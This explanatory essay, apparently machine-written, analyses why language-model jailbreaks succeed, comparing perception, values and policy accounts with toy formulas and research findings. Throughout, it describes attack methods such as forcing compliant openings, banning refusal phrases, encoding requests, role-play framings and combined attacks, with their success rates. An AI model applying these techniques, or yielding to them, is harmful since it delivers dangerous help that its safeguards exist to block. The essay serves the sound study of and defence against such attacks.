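# Why Jailbreaks Work: Failures of Perception, Values or Policy in Language Models

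## What a jailbreak is, and three explanations of why it works

A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that gets a language model to give help that its safety training or other safeguards should have blocked. Developers train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse requests for things like malware or advice on committing a crime. This training mostly works when someone asks outright, but much less well when they ask in an unusual way. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) put 32 harmful requests directly to GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, then among the best models available. GPT-4 answered one and Claude answered none. They then tried 28 attacks, and for every request at least one attack worked on each model. Developers have worked hard on the problem since, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) still describes a model fully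 immune to jailbreaks as "probably impossible".

Researchers disagree about why jailbreaks work. The model may misread the request and mistake something dangerous for something harmless (the perception account). It may read the request correctly but give another aim, such as following instructions, more weight than avoiding harm (the values account). Or safety training may have left it with a narrow habit of refusing, which recognizing harm does not reliably trigger (the policy account). The answer matters for deciding what developers should fix and for predicting whether more capable models will be harder or easier to jailbreak.

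### What counts as a jailbreak

Wei and colleagues define a jailbreak attack as an attempt to get an on-topic answer to a request that a model refuses, P, by sending an altered prompt, P′, instead. One of the milder requests in their tests was for tools to cut down a stop sign, which both models refused. They sort the results into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases. The unclear cases include replies that miss the point, such as directions for making a bath bomb when the attacker wanted a bomb.

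The survey *SoK* (2026) turns this into a formal test. The model receives P′ and returns a reply R, and the attempt succeeds only if Judge(R, P) is true. The judge compares the reply with the original request P rather than with P′, because the alteration may have disguised what the attacker wanted. A prompt therefore fails the test if the model replies without answering the original request. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that pass. Wei and colleagues did not grade answers for accuracy, so their rates measure how often refusals broke down, not how useful the answers were.

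Some related attacks fall outside the definition. Retraining a model to remove its refusals changes the model itself, and the US standards agency NIST (2025) calls this fine-tuning circumvention. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in a web page or e-mail that the model will later read on a user's behalf. NIST limits "jailbreak" to attacks by the system's main user, who can only send prompts, but adds that people who plant instructions often use jailbreak techniques.

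Jailbreaks also differ in reach. Anthropic distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one specific behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a whole class of behaviours. An attacker can reuse a universal jailbreak by swapping in a new harmful request from the same domain, and it will usually still work.

### How a model learns to refuse

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes how likely each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run the model on billions or trillions of examples of text (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026) and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, to reduce its prediction errors. The result is a base model, which is fluent and well informed and has no particular tendency to refuse anything.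 Millière (2025), in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, imagines giving a base model the title of a home manual for making a biological weapon. The manual itself is a plausible continuation, so the model will probably write one, and the instructions may be accurate if the training text contained them.

Later stages turn the base model into an assistant. Instruction training uses example prompts paired with good responses, so that the model answers a question where a base model might just produce similar questions. Preference training often follows. Human raters compare several responses to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the language model until the second model scores its responses highly. Raters typically look for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

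Safety training is the part of this later training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Wei and colleagues stress that it uses a much smaller and less varied set of texts than pretraining. The same weights that predict text and follow instructions also have to produce the refusals, since safety training does not add a separate set of rules for the model to consult.

Before replying to a prompt, the model represents each token as a long list of numbers and updates that list in a series of layers. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) calls this list the token's hidden state. Anyone with the model's weights can record these states, or edit them partway through the computation and see how the reply changes. If harmful requests reliably produce a different pattern of states from harmless ones, that pattern is a harm representation.

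It matters where in the prompt a researcher measures a signal, because the signal can be strong at the request and faint by the time the answer starts. Chat models receive special marker tokens between the user's text and the reply, and these are the last thing the model processes before it begins to answer. Chowdhury and colleagues measure the request and the markers separately.

Many recent models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning in ordinary language, before the final answer. This gives researchers a second kind of evidence, but the written reasoning may not match the computation that produced the answer.

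### Three places where a refusal can fail

In the simplest picture, refusing a harmful request takes three steps. The model must recognise the harm, weigh avoiding it against its other aims, and turn the result into a refusal. A model recognises harm if its internal activity separates harmful requests from harmless ones in a form that later computation can use. An aim has weight to the extent that it changes what the model writes. Using these terms does not imply that the model is conscious.

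The perception account holds that a jailbreak works because the model barely recognizes the harm in a request, for example when the request is hidden in a poem or surrounded by unrelated text. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) tested this idea by measuring a harm signal at the end of the user's instruction. In most of the models it covered, the signal was markedly weaker for successful jailbreaks. However, poems and distracting text weakened the signal most but were not the most successful attacks, so the size of the drop cannot fully explain why jailbreaks succeed.

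A model can also misread who is speaking. A chat model receives the developer's instructions, the user's messages and its own earlier reasoning as one stream of tokens, with tags to mark which is which. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models identify the speaker largely by how a passage sounds and give the tags too little weight. If so, a model might recognize a request as dangerous and still comply, because it has mistaken an outsider's words for text from a source with more authority. A model can also misread the purpose of the answer, for example by mistaking a real plan for a scene in a novel. All of these are failures of perception.

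On the values account, the model gets the facts right but gives avoiding harm less weight than complying. Wei and colleagues call the underlying conflict "competing objectives". Millière similarly argues that developers train models to follow norms of both helpfulness and harmlessness, and that the most stubborn attacks set these norms against each other. The model may give too little weight to avoiding harm in general, or the prompt may make the pull towards complying unusually strong, for instance by including many instructions about staying in character.

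The policy account takes its name from reinforcement learning, where a policy is the learned mapping from inputs to replies. Safety training rewards refusals on a sample of prompts. A model can get that reward by learning a habit of refusing prompts that look like those in the sample. It may then fail to refuse a harmful prompt that looks different, even though it represents the prompt as harmful. One version of this account, shallow safety alignment, holds that the training mainly changes the first few tokens of the reply. Millière also partly supports the policy account, since he thinks current training instils only "shallow behavioral dispositions" and no ability to reason through a conflict between norms.

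The policy account holds only if recognition and refusal are separable inside the model, and there is evidence that they are. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* tested this by asking a model whether a harmless request could cause harm while shifting its hidden states along either a harmfulness direction or a refusal direction. Shifting them along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from no to yes, while shifting them along the refusal direction generally left it at no, even though that shift is enough to make a model refuse harmless requests. Chowdhury and colleagues call the proposed link between recognition and refusal the safety relay.

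Wei and colleagues' other category, mismatched generalization, includes inputs that the model can handle but that its safety training didn't cover. A jailbreak of this kind is a failure of perception if the model doesn't detect the harm in the unfamiliar input, or of policy if it detects the harm but doesn't refuse.

### A toy formula

A small formula makes the three faults easier to compare. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and nobody has fitted it to a real model:

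log-odds of refusing = g × w × s − d

Here s is the harm the model perceives, from 0 to 1, w is the weight on avoiding harm, g is how strongly recognition of harm affects the reply, and d is the pull towards complying. The probability of refusing is 1 / (1 + e^−(log-odds)), so log-odds of zero mean an even chance. The first row below is a plain harmful request, and each of the other rows changes one number.

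| Case | s | w | g | d | Log-odds | Refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 0.95 | 10 | 1 | 3 | 6.5 | 99.8% |
| Harm goes mostly unperceived | 0.2 | 10 | 1 | 3 | −1.0 | 27% |
| Strong pull towards complying | 0.95 | 10 | 1 | 10.5 | −1.0 | 27% |
| Weak link from recognition to reply | 0.95 | 10 | 0.21 | 3 | −1.0 | 27% |
| Low weight on avoiding harm | 0.95 | 2.1 | 1 | 3 | −1.0 | 27% |

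The refusal rate falls from 99.8% to about 27% in all four cases, so we can't tell from that rate alone whether the fault is in perception (s), values (d or w) or policy (g).

More testing of the same kind helps a little. The tester could wrap a borderline request, with s = 0.5, in the same jailbreak. If the jailbreak works by raising d to 10.5, the model refuses this request 0.4% of the time. If it works by cutting g to 0.21, the model refuses 12% of the time. Changing d shifts the log-odds of refusal by the same amount for every request, while changing g alters how steeply they rise with perceived harm. The tester can therefore, in principle, tell the two apart by using requests that vary in perceived harm.

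No set of requests can determine g and w separately, because they enter the formula only as a product. A g of 0.21 with a w of 10 gives the same refusals on every request as a g of 1 with a w of 2.1. You therefore cannot tell from a model's replies whether it "does not care" about harm or "does not connect" harm to its reply. Ye and colleagues face a similar problem with speakers. When a model obeys text from a source it should ignore, you cannot tell from the output alone whether it mistook the source or identified it correctly and disregarded its rank. To distinguish these cases, researchers have to look inside the model or change something there.

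The formula does not fully describe real attacks. *HARC* (2026) tracks a harm signal and a refusal signal under three well-known jailbreaks. A role-play attack suppressed the refusal signal while the model read the prompt but left the harm signal intact, which is roughly what a low g would look like. An attack that presents the request as a coding task suppressed both signals. The third attack, PAIR, uses a second model to keep rewriting the prompt. It pushed the harm signal below zero while the refusal signal rose, and no setting of s and g captures that combination. The formula also leaves out timing. Under the role-play attack and PAIR, both signals came back strongly once the model was already writing its answer, too late to change the response.

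### What each account predicts

The accounts earn their keep by predicting different things about evidence other than refusal rates.

| | Inside the model during a jailbreak | In its stated reasoning | Repairs that should work | Effect of greater capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | The harm representation weakens, or the model represents the speaker or purpose wrongly | Treats the request as harmless, or as coming from someone entitled to ask | Training on disguised requests; clearer signals of who is speaking | Harder to jailbreak, apart from disguises that only a capable model can read |
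| Values | The harm representation stays strong up to the start of the reply, and another aim outweighs it | Names the harm, then gives a reason to go ahead | Training that shifts the trade-off towards avoiding harm | Little change by itself; the outcome depends on what training rewards |
| Policy | The harm representation stays strong at the request, and the refusal signal is weak where the reply begins | Names the harm if asked separately, but passes over it, or mentions it to no effect, on the way to the reply | Training that ties refusal to recognised harm, on unfamiliar inputs and throughout the reply | Easier to jailbreak, if new abilities outrun refusal training |

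The first column separates perception from the other two fairly well but is much worse at separating values from policy. A model that weighed the harm and decided that other considerations outweighed it might also show a weak refusal signal at the start of its reply, because it was not going to refuse.

A model's stated reasoning also leaves more than one explanation open. In *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025), models given extra training in reasoning complied with 60–95% of the harmful requests in a standard test set. When asked to label the same requests safe or unsafe, they labelled 95–99% of them unsafe. This is evidence against a simple inability to recognise the harm, although a model might still reason its way to a more benign reading of a request before answering. The result is consistent with a failure of either values or policy.

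A repair that stops a jailbreak does not by itself show which fault let the jailbreak work. *HARC* proposes a repair based on the policy account, coupling the harm and refusal signals so that one triggers the other. But because g and w multiply, a developer could also compensate for a g of 0.21 by raising w from 10 to about 48, and the toy model would again refuse the jailbroken request 99.8% of the time. The higher w would also make the model refuse more innocent requests. For an ordinary request that sounds slightly sensitive, with s = 0.1 and no jailbreak (so g = 1), the refusal rate would rise from 12% to about 85%. If a repair works against jailbreaks but sharply increases refusals of innocent requests, it has probably changed the wrong term.

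The formula gives a rough idea of how much the benefit of a more capable model depends on why the jailbreak works. If the model perceives the harm almost perfectly, with s = 0.99 even under attack, a jailbreak that relied on hiding the harm stops working. Refusals rise from 27% to 35% if the jailbreak worked through d, and to 28% if it worked through g. Greater capability can also give attackers new methods. When Wei and colleagues wrote harmful requests in a standard computer encoding, GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not understand them, but GPT-4 could, and it answered about a third. They concluded that scale alone would not fix either of their two failure modes.

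### The model and the system around it

All three explanations concern the model, but most people use a model only as part of a larger system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. A system may also include safeguard classifiers, which are separate models that check inputs or outputs and block those they judge harmful. Two systems can share an underlying model but have different safeguards, as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 do. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small group of trusted partners. In a follow-up post, Anthropic lists the other layers around its classifiers as access controls, the model's own safety training, and monitoring after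 the fact.

A refusal from such a system is hard to interpret because it may come from the model or from a classifier that blocked the request. Anthropic deliberately sets the classifier's threshold low enough to catch many requests that are probably innocent, so even a block does not mean that the classifier rated the request as dangerous. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, the system passes it to an older model, Opus 4.8, so the user may get an answer that Fable 5 did not write.

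Layers help most when they fail on different prompts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a tenth of attacks get past the model and a tenth get past the classifier. If the failures are independent, one attack in a hundred gets past both, but that rises to one in ten if the same disguises fool both. NIST warns that detection systems may have failures that correlate with those of the models they monitor. Still, a good classifier can greatly reduce a product's attack success rate without making the model behind it any harder to jailbreak.

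## Theoretical arguments for each explanation

The theoretical arguments about jailbreaks concern the model on its own, because classifiers can make up for a model's weakness but don't explain it. Many of these arguments start from the two failure modes that Wei and colleagues described in 2023. Researchers still sort attacks by these failure modes, as in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026).

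### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

An attacker exploits competing objectives by writing a prompt that forces the model to choose between a harmful answer and a reply that its training to predict text and follow instructions heavily penalizes.

In one simple attack, the user tells the model to begin its reply with an enthusiastic, compliant phrase. The instruction is harmless in itself, and training discourages models from refusing harmless instructions, so the model writes the phrase. A refusal is then unlikely, because refusals almost never follow such openings in the text the model learned from. In a related attack, the user forbids the usual wording of refusals, which makes other openings more likely.

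Wei and colleagues trace the problem to the training objective. Their example is InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that GPT-4 builds on. Its training rewarded responses that human raters would prefer, but also penalized the model for moving away from its initial version and for getting worse at predicting ordinary text.

A simplified version shows why this matters. Leave out the text-prediction term, suppose that training works perfectly, and consider a choice between one refusal and one harmful answer. A standard result in reinforcement learning then gives:

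log-odds of refusing = starting log-odds + (reward for refusing − reward for answering) / k

The starting log-odds are those of the model before this training, and k is the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reward term is 7. If the starting model is equally likely to refuse or answer, the trained model refuses 99.9% of the time. If a prompt makes refusing so unnatural that the starting log-odds fall to −10, the total is −3 and the trained model refuses only 5% of the time. The reward for refusing is the same in both cases, but in the second it is too small to offset the low starting log-odds.

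This is a values explanation, because the model gives avoiding harm the same weight as before but a stronger motive outweighs it, as when d rises in the toy formula. The attack also depends on a weakness in the learned habit of refusing, which belongs to the policy account. The model refuses at the start of a reply or not at all, and the attack would fail if the model could stop halfway through a harmful answer.

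Mismatched generalization is harder to classify, because it can be a failure of either perception or policy. Wei and colleagues write that the model responds "without safety considerations" when a request arrives in a cipher or a rare language, which fits both explanations. To answer an encoded request, the model must decode it well enough to work out the topic, but it may still not represent the request as harmful, since it may detect harm reliably only in ordinary prose. Or it may represent the harm as usual but not refuse, because training linked harm to refusal only in ordinary prose.

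Wei and colleagues could not look inside GPT-4 or Claude to tell these explanations apart, and say they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly. They propose "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect. If the problem is perception, parity requires that whatever detects harm can read everything the model can, because a weaker filter can't flag a message it can't decode. If the problem is policy, detection has already reached parity, and developers need to extend the refusals.

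Pfau's *A frame for thinking about adversarial attacks vs jailbreaks* makes a different distinction, between cognition attacks and generalization attacks. Cognition attacks use inputs that combine a particular model's generally useful internal circuits in pathological ways, such as gibberish strings found by automated search. Generalization attacks exploit situations where training didn't determine what the model should do. Pfau imagines a user who asks how to build a bomb because someone has threatened to kill them if they don't. Training on sincere, ordinary questions doesn't determine how a model should answer that.

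Pfau counts requests in Base64, a standard computer encoding, as cognition attacks, while Wei and colleagues treat them as the clearest case of mismatched generalization. The category affects which defenses should work. Pfau expects rewording prompts and filtering inputs to stop many cognition attacks, because those attacks depend on the exact form of the input. The same measures should do little against generalization attacks, where the request is often stated openly. Roughly, cognition attacks fit the perception account, and generalization attacks fit values or policy.

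Pfau also predicts that capable models' resistance to generalization attacks will improve steadily with more training data and exploration, but calls the effect on cognition attacks "less clear". Wei and colleagues warn that scale may make mismatched generalization worse, but their warning applies when a model's abilities grow and its safety training doesn't. Pfau assumes that the training data grows too. They disagree mostly about whether safety training will keep pace, which neither argument can settle.

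### Millière on conflicting norms

Wei and colleagues explain where the conflict between aims comes from. Millière asks why models handle it so badly when people constantly face conflicting norms and mostly cope. He defines alignment by how a model behaves, which lets him avoid the question of whether a model can have moral values.

His argument starts with the three norms of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A normative conflict arises when norms require an agent to do two things it can't do together. Harmlessness conflicts with helpfulness when the help would cause harm, and with honesty when the truth is dangerous. The model then has to violate one of the norms, and an attacker can try to choose which.

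Millière sorts attacks into four kinds: disguising the request, supplying examples of compliance, giving the model a role to play, and exploiting a conflict between norms. Many real attacks combine several kinds, but he thinks exploiting conflicts is the most effective. Sometimes the attacker makes refusing seem more harmful. For example, a student might say they will lose a debating competition unless the model argues for a hateful position. Other times the attacker makes harmlessness seem irrelevant, for instance by presenting the exchange as fiction.

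The next step is a comparison with people. Philosophers distinguish a prima facie duty, which counts in favour of an act but can be outweighed, from what a person ought to do all things considered. In an example from W. D. Ross, someone can keep a promise or prevent a serious accident, but not both. Most people can think this through and conclude that preventing the accident matters more. Psychologists who favour dual-process theories describe this as slow, reflective thinking overriding a fast, intuitive response.

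People fall for similar tricks. A scammer might pose as a colleague who is locked out of files just before a deadline, creating a conflict between an employee's duties to help and to protect information. These scams work better on people who are stressed, overworked or inattentive. Millière infers that deliberation usually protects people, and that they become vulnerable when something interferes with it.

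Ordinary language models, he argues, have no such protection. Preference training leaves dangerous knowledge in place, and the refusals it teaches extend only to similar prompts. A model that learns to refuse questions about building bombs will probably refuse questions about missiles, but may not refuse the same question in an unfamiliar setting. When a prompt activates two conflicting dispositions, the model follows the stronger one, and the attacker's wording can determine which is stronger. Developers can train the model to resist each new attack, but only after attackers have found it.

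On this view, which combines the values and policy accounts, the model prioritizes the wrong aim when two conflict because it can't judge which matters more in the circumstances. Giving harmlessness more weight wouldn't fix that. The model would then refuse legitimate debate practice too, because it still couldn't tell when harmlessness should take priority.

Millière discusses an objection that amounts to the perception account. One notorious attack asked models to play a dead grandmother who used to recite the recipe for a weapon at bedtime. Perhaps such attacks succeed because the model doesn't notice that the story is absurd. He gives three replies:

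1. Many successful attacks use plausible stories. If the student really were preparing for a debate, the conflict between helping and avoiding harm would remain.
2. Models can recognize an implausible story when someone asks them about it directly.
3. A far-fetched story is usually not enough by itself to make an attack work.

The first reply is the strongest, because it describes a conflict that better perception would not remove. The second doesn't fully support Millière's argument, because a model that can spot an absurd story when asked may still fail to do so while composing an answer. The perception account is about what the model represents while it composes the answer, so evidence of what it knows in general can't refute the account.

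Another objection is that developers could fix the problem by changing how the model represents harmful content internally, without the model having to deliberate. Millière replies that attackers can get around such methods and that the methods make models refuse many more harmless requests. He also concedes that deliberation wouldn't stop every attack. Meaningless strings, for example, don't work by exploiting norms, but a separate classifier can catch them fairly easily.

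The strongest objection to Millière's argument is that people deliberate and still get fooled. He answers that this happens when they deliberate badly or not at all, and that highly trained people, such as officials who handle national secrets, are remarkably hard to manipulate. But someone with false information can reason well and still make the wrong decision, and a chatbot usually can't check what users say about themselves. Reasoning can also help the attacker. The models in *Self-Jailbreaking* sometimes justified harmful answers by assuming, without being told, that the user meant well.

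Millière's standard requires a model to detect conflicts between norms reliably, judge how much each norm matters in context, resolve the conflict in a principled way, and act on the result. Producing a chain of thought is not enough. Models that reasoned about safety and then ignored their own conclusions would fail the last requirement.

### Do jailbreaks show that a model has the wrong goal?

A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, draws a more worrying conclusion from similar facts. Inner misalignment means that a model has learned a goal that differs from the one its training was meant to teach, even though the training rewarded the right behaviour. The post's target is "alignment by default", the view that capable models will pick up human values fairly easily because the text they learn from is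 full of them. Its argument runs as follows:

1. Some requests are unambiguously harmful, such as a request for a nerve agent recipe.
2. The model knows that answering them is bad, apparently even while jailbroken.
3. The training signal was correct, because no rater marked such a recipe as a good response.
4. AI companies have strong commercial, regulatory and reputational reasons to stop jailbreaks.
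5. Cheap tricks still work, such as translating a request or putting it in the past tense.
6. The model therefore hasn't adopted the rule against helping people cause serious harm. It has learned narrower rules that happen to produce the right refusals in training.

The post argues that if alignment by default worked anywhere, it should work for a rule this simple, which is common in the training text and which developers have reinforced for years.

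The conclusion is closer to the policy account, although the phrase "inner misalignment" suggests that the model has bad values. Narrow rules that fail on unfamiliar prompts are a shallow habit, and the argument holds even if the model has no harmful goals.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which conflates two kinds of knowledge. A model may have learned from its training text that people disapprove of nerve agents without recognizing that a particular request is for one. Several of the post's examples use obscure encodings or rare languages, where the model would most plausibly fail to recognize the request. Models can often label a harmful request correctly when asked about it separately, which supports the premise, but only measurements taken during the jailbreak can test the premise properly.

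Commenters on the post also argued that an agent with good values can still be deceived. One mentioned the novel *Ender's Game*, in which a boy destroys an alien planet because he believes he is playing a simulation. Another argued that many jailbreaks work by describing unusual circumstances in which helping would be right if the story were true. On this view the model is gullible rather than corrupt, and the fact that moral excuses work on it suggests it has learned some morality. An older LessWrong post, *stop posting prompt injections on twitter and calling it "misalignment"*, similarly classes jailbreaks as misuse and points out that con artists and politicians regularly trick people into acting against their values.

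This reply works for some jailbreaks but not others. One way to check is to suppose that everything in the prompt is true and ask whether the model should then help. If a user claims to need to hotwire their own car to get a relative to hospital, the answer is probably yes, so a model that helps a user who is lying has made a factual mistake. But translating a request for a nerve agent into Zulu, or adding a string of gibberish, gives the model no reason to answer it. The model also shouldn't write hate speech for Millière's debating student, even if the competition is real. Deception therefore explains some jailbreaks, which fit the perception account, but not the simple tricks on which the post mainly relies.

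Another reply is that values belong to a character, or persona, and not to the model as a whole. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. A role-play jailbreak might then leave the Assistant's values intact but have a different character write the answer.

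On this view, a role-play jailbreak is an unusual values failure. The Assistant still gives a high weight to avoiding harm, but the text now comes from a character that gives it a low weight. This explanation works less well for gibberish attacks, because it isn't obvious why a random-looking string would suggest a different character. Marks and colleagues suggest that such strings exploit bugs in the underlying model, which keeps simulating the Assistant but does it badly. They compare this to changing a character's behaviour by getting the author drunk. They say they don't know how much of a model's behaviour personas explain.

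Andreoletti, who defended the post in the comments, answered that the whole model has to be safe. Alignment by default requires that it be easy both to give the Assistant good values and to make the Assistant dominant enough to stay in control when someone attacks it. Andreoletti takes jailbreaks as strong evidence that dominance is not easy to achieve, and weaker evidence that good values are not. The commenter who had raised the persona objection largely agreed about dominance, but pointed to research on keeping the Assistant persona stable. The persona objection changes the explanation of jailbreaks more than it supports alignment by default, because a product with a well-behaved Assistant is still unsafe if users can easily replace that Assistant.

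The remaining reply is that jailbreaks show imperfect alignment, which isn't the same as misalignment. A comment on *Eliciting bad contexts*, a post about searching for prompts that make models misbehave, points out that an attacker with enough freedom to optimize the input can make a language model produce almost anything. It cites a result in which controlling the numbers that represent a single input token was enough to dictate about 124 tokens of output, with a 50% success rate. Chat users don't have that kind of control, but if one bad input is enough to call a model misaligned, then every model is misaligned and the word no longer distinguishes between them.

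The best defence of the post's argument is that its example jailbreaks take little effort. A model that fails only after a vast automated search has learned the rule better than one that fails when a request is put in the past tense. Misalignment is then a matter of degree, measured partly by how hard an attacker has to work. On this view, the post's case against alignment by default holds up reasonably well, at least if supporters of alignment by default expect current models to behave robustly. Its case for inner misalignment is weaker, because it depends on the model recognizing the harm in each attack.

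### Can every imperfect model be jailbroken?

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves a theorem that is narrower than the claim people often cite it to support, that no degree of alignment short of perfection is enough.

It uses a scoring function B, which gives every sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on some type of behaviour, such as politeness. A model's behaviour after a prompt is the average score of the next sentence it would write. The theorem then makes three assumptions:

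1. The model's probability distribution over text, P, is a mixture of a badly behaved component P₋ and a better behaved one P₊, so that P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊, with α greater than 0.
2. The two components stay distinguishable. After any number of sentences drawn from P₋, the next sentence from P₋ carries, on average, more than β units of evidence that it came from P₋ and not P₊, with β greater than 0. (Formally, the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence exceeds β.)
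3. The bad component is bad after every prompt. Its average score is never above some negative number γ.

Under these assumptions, for every ε greater than 0 there is a prompt after which the whole model's average score is below γ + ε. A prompt of this many sentences is enough, using natural logarithms:

(1/β) × [log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4]

The idea behind the proof is Bayesian updating. A mixture responds to a prompt as though it were working out which component had written the text so far:

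odds of P₋ after the prompt = α/(1 − α) × P₋(prompt)/P₊(prompt)

Each sentence that is more likely under P₋ multiplies the odds, so it adds to the log-odds. If the bad component starts with a weight of one in a million, the log-odds start at −13.8. If each sentence then adds 1, it takes about 14 sentences to reach even odds.

| Sentences in the prompt | Log-odds of the bad component | Its weight |
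|---|---|---|
| 0 | −13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 7 | −6.8 | 0.1% |
| 10 | −3.8 | 2% |
| 12 | −1.8 | 14% |
| 14 | 0.2 | 55% |
| 16 | 2.2 | 90% |
| 18 | 4.2 | 98.5% |

The model seems to change very little over the first ten sentences, and then it changes quickly. Making bad behaviour rarer also helps less than one might expect. In this example, if further training made the bad component a thousand times less likely, the attacker would need only seven more sentences.

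The theorem guarantees that a suitable prompt can bring the model's average score down to just above the bad component's own score, γ, or lower. If γ is −0.3 and every sentence scores either −1 or +1, an average of γ means that about 65% of sentences are bad. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a prompt can make any behaviour with a nonzero probability almost certain, though people often say it does. A commenter on the inner-misalignment post made this claim, then retracted it after rereading the paper. The result also covers only the next sentence, so it doesn't guarantee a long and accurate set of instructions.

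A nonzero probability of bad behavior isn't enough to satisfy the theorem's assumptions either. Any distribution can be split into two parts, one worse behaved than the other, but the theorem applies only if the worse part remains bad after every possible prompt and stays distinguishable from the better part. A model might produce a dangerous sentence once in a billion attempts without having a part that meets these conditions. The paper's abstract is easy to misread on this point because it refers to "any behavior that has a finite probability" and only alludes to the conditions with the phrase "within the limits of this framework".

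Even if such a prompt exists, an attacker may not be able to find it. Another commenter compared these prompts to passwords, which attackers often can't guess. Wolf and colleagues construct their prompt by sampling from P₋, which a real attacker can't access directly, but they showed that a substitute can work. They trained a copy of Llama 2 13B chat, a small open model from Meta, to behave badly, sampled sentences from the copy and gave them to the original. Fitting their formula to the results suggested that about three sentences should be enough to change the original model's behaviour, and it did change at roughly that length. They tested disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, which are much milder than helping with a weapon.

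In the same experiments, the estimated β was about five times larger after safety training than before. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that preference training makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct from good behaviour, so that each bad sentence has a larger effect. If training doubled log(1/α) from 14 to 28 but raised β from 1 to 5, the prompt needed for even odds would shrink from 14 sentences to fewer than 6.

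Later work supports treating prompts as evidence, but not the assumption in the 14-sentence example that each sentence adds the same amount. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave small open models up to 128 examples of a character, such as a psychopath or a narcissist, answering yes-or-no questions. The models' tendency to answer in character followed the same slow start and sudden rise, and a formula based on log-odds predicted held-out results with a correlation of 0.98. However, each new example added less evidence than the one before. If the total evidence grew with the square root of the number of sentences, the one-in-a-million component would need about 191 sentences to reach even odds, instead of 14.

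*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) makes a similar correction for redundant examples, and counts harmless examples as evidence in the other direction. Wolf and colleagues extend their theorem to conversations and find that a model's own well-behaved replies, such as refusals, can also strengthen the good component, so the attacker has to write more in total. A protective instruction at the start also forces the attacker to write more, but only in proportion to the instruction's length. Generating n replies and keeping the best adds just log(n)/β sentences to what the attacker must write, or about seven sentences for a thousand replies when β is 1.

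None of this favours any one of the three accounts, because the mathematics doesn't depend on why the bad component is bad. The component could correspond to a character who recognizes harm and doesn't care, to ordinary text prediction without the habit of refusing, or to a reading of the prompt as innocent. *Blink of an eye* (2025) uses the same kind of mixture and concludes that a jailbreak occurs when the unaligned component gives the text a much higher probability than the aligned one. That could happen under any of the three accounts.

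The theorem also doesn't rule out every defense. It doesn't apply if training removes the bad component completely, and an attacker can't use a jailbreak that is too long for the model's input limit or too hard to find. It covers only the model's own text, so it doesn't apply to a separate monitor that can block a reply altogether.

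## Behavioural experiments: what jailbroken models do and say

Experiments can help to choose between the accounts where the mathematics can't, and the easiest to run need only a model's replies. Researchers can vary an attack and count how often it works, or compare a model's response to a request with its answers to questions about that request.

### Attacks designed from a theory

In 2023 Wei and colleagues used their two failure modes to design new attacks. They also combined simple attacks, used language models to automate parts of the process, and took four popular prompts from a jailbreak-sharing website. Half of their 32 test requests came from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, and they adapted the other half from Anthropic's red-teaming data, a record of testers trying to provoke bad behaviour. The developers had therefore already worked on requests like these.

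For several attacks they also wrote a control, a near-copy without the feature thought to make the attack work. They labelled all the replies by hand. The table shows the share of the 32 requests that the model answered with each version.

| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Request sent unaltered | 3% | 0% |
| Demand for a compliant opening | 22% | 0% |
| Control: demand for a neutral greeting | 6% | 0% |
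| Ban on the usual wording of refusals | 25% | 16% |
| Control: the same rules, inverted | 0% | 0% |
| Request and reply both encoded | 34% | 38% |
| Only the request encoded | 9% | 0% |
| Only the reply encoded | 6% | 3% |
| Popular role-play prompt | 75% | 0% |
| Several simple attacks combined | 94% | 81% |

Each request accounts for about three percentage points, so with GPT-4 the demand for a compliant opening worked on seven requests and its control on two. The combined attacks remained effective on 317 further requests, which GPT-4 had generated and the researchers did not look at until they had collected the replies. The best attack on each model succeeded on 93% of these requests with GPT-4 and 89% with Claude.

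The controls show that the content of these instructions matters, not just their oddness. They are weaker evidence about why the attacks work. An attack that works as predicted supports a theory only if rival theories would have predicted something else. If refusal is a habit that operates at the start of a reply, demanding a compliant opening should also work, whether or not the model weighs competing objectives. GPT-4 still refused 29 requests when told to open with a neutral greeting, which counts against a crude version of this idea in which the model can refuse only in its first word or two. Claude resisted the demand for a compliant opening every time, but the theory of competing objectives could have accommodated either result, because it does not predict which objective will prevail.

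GPT-4 refused 28 of the 32 encoded requests when it could reply in ordinary text. It could evidently decode most of them and detect a problem, unless it refused them simply because they were encoded. It complied far more often when it also had to encode its reply. Wei and colleagues infer that the part of the reply the model has already written helps to trigger a refusal. If so, refusal depends on the form of the answer as well as on the harm in the request, which fits the policy account.

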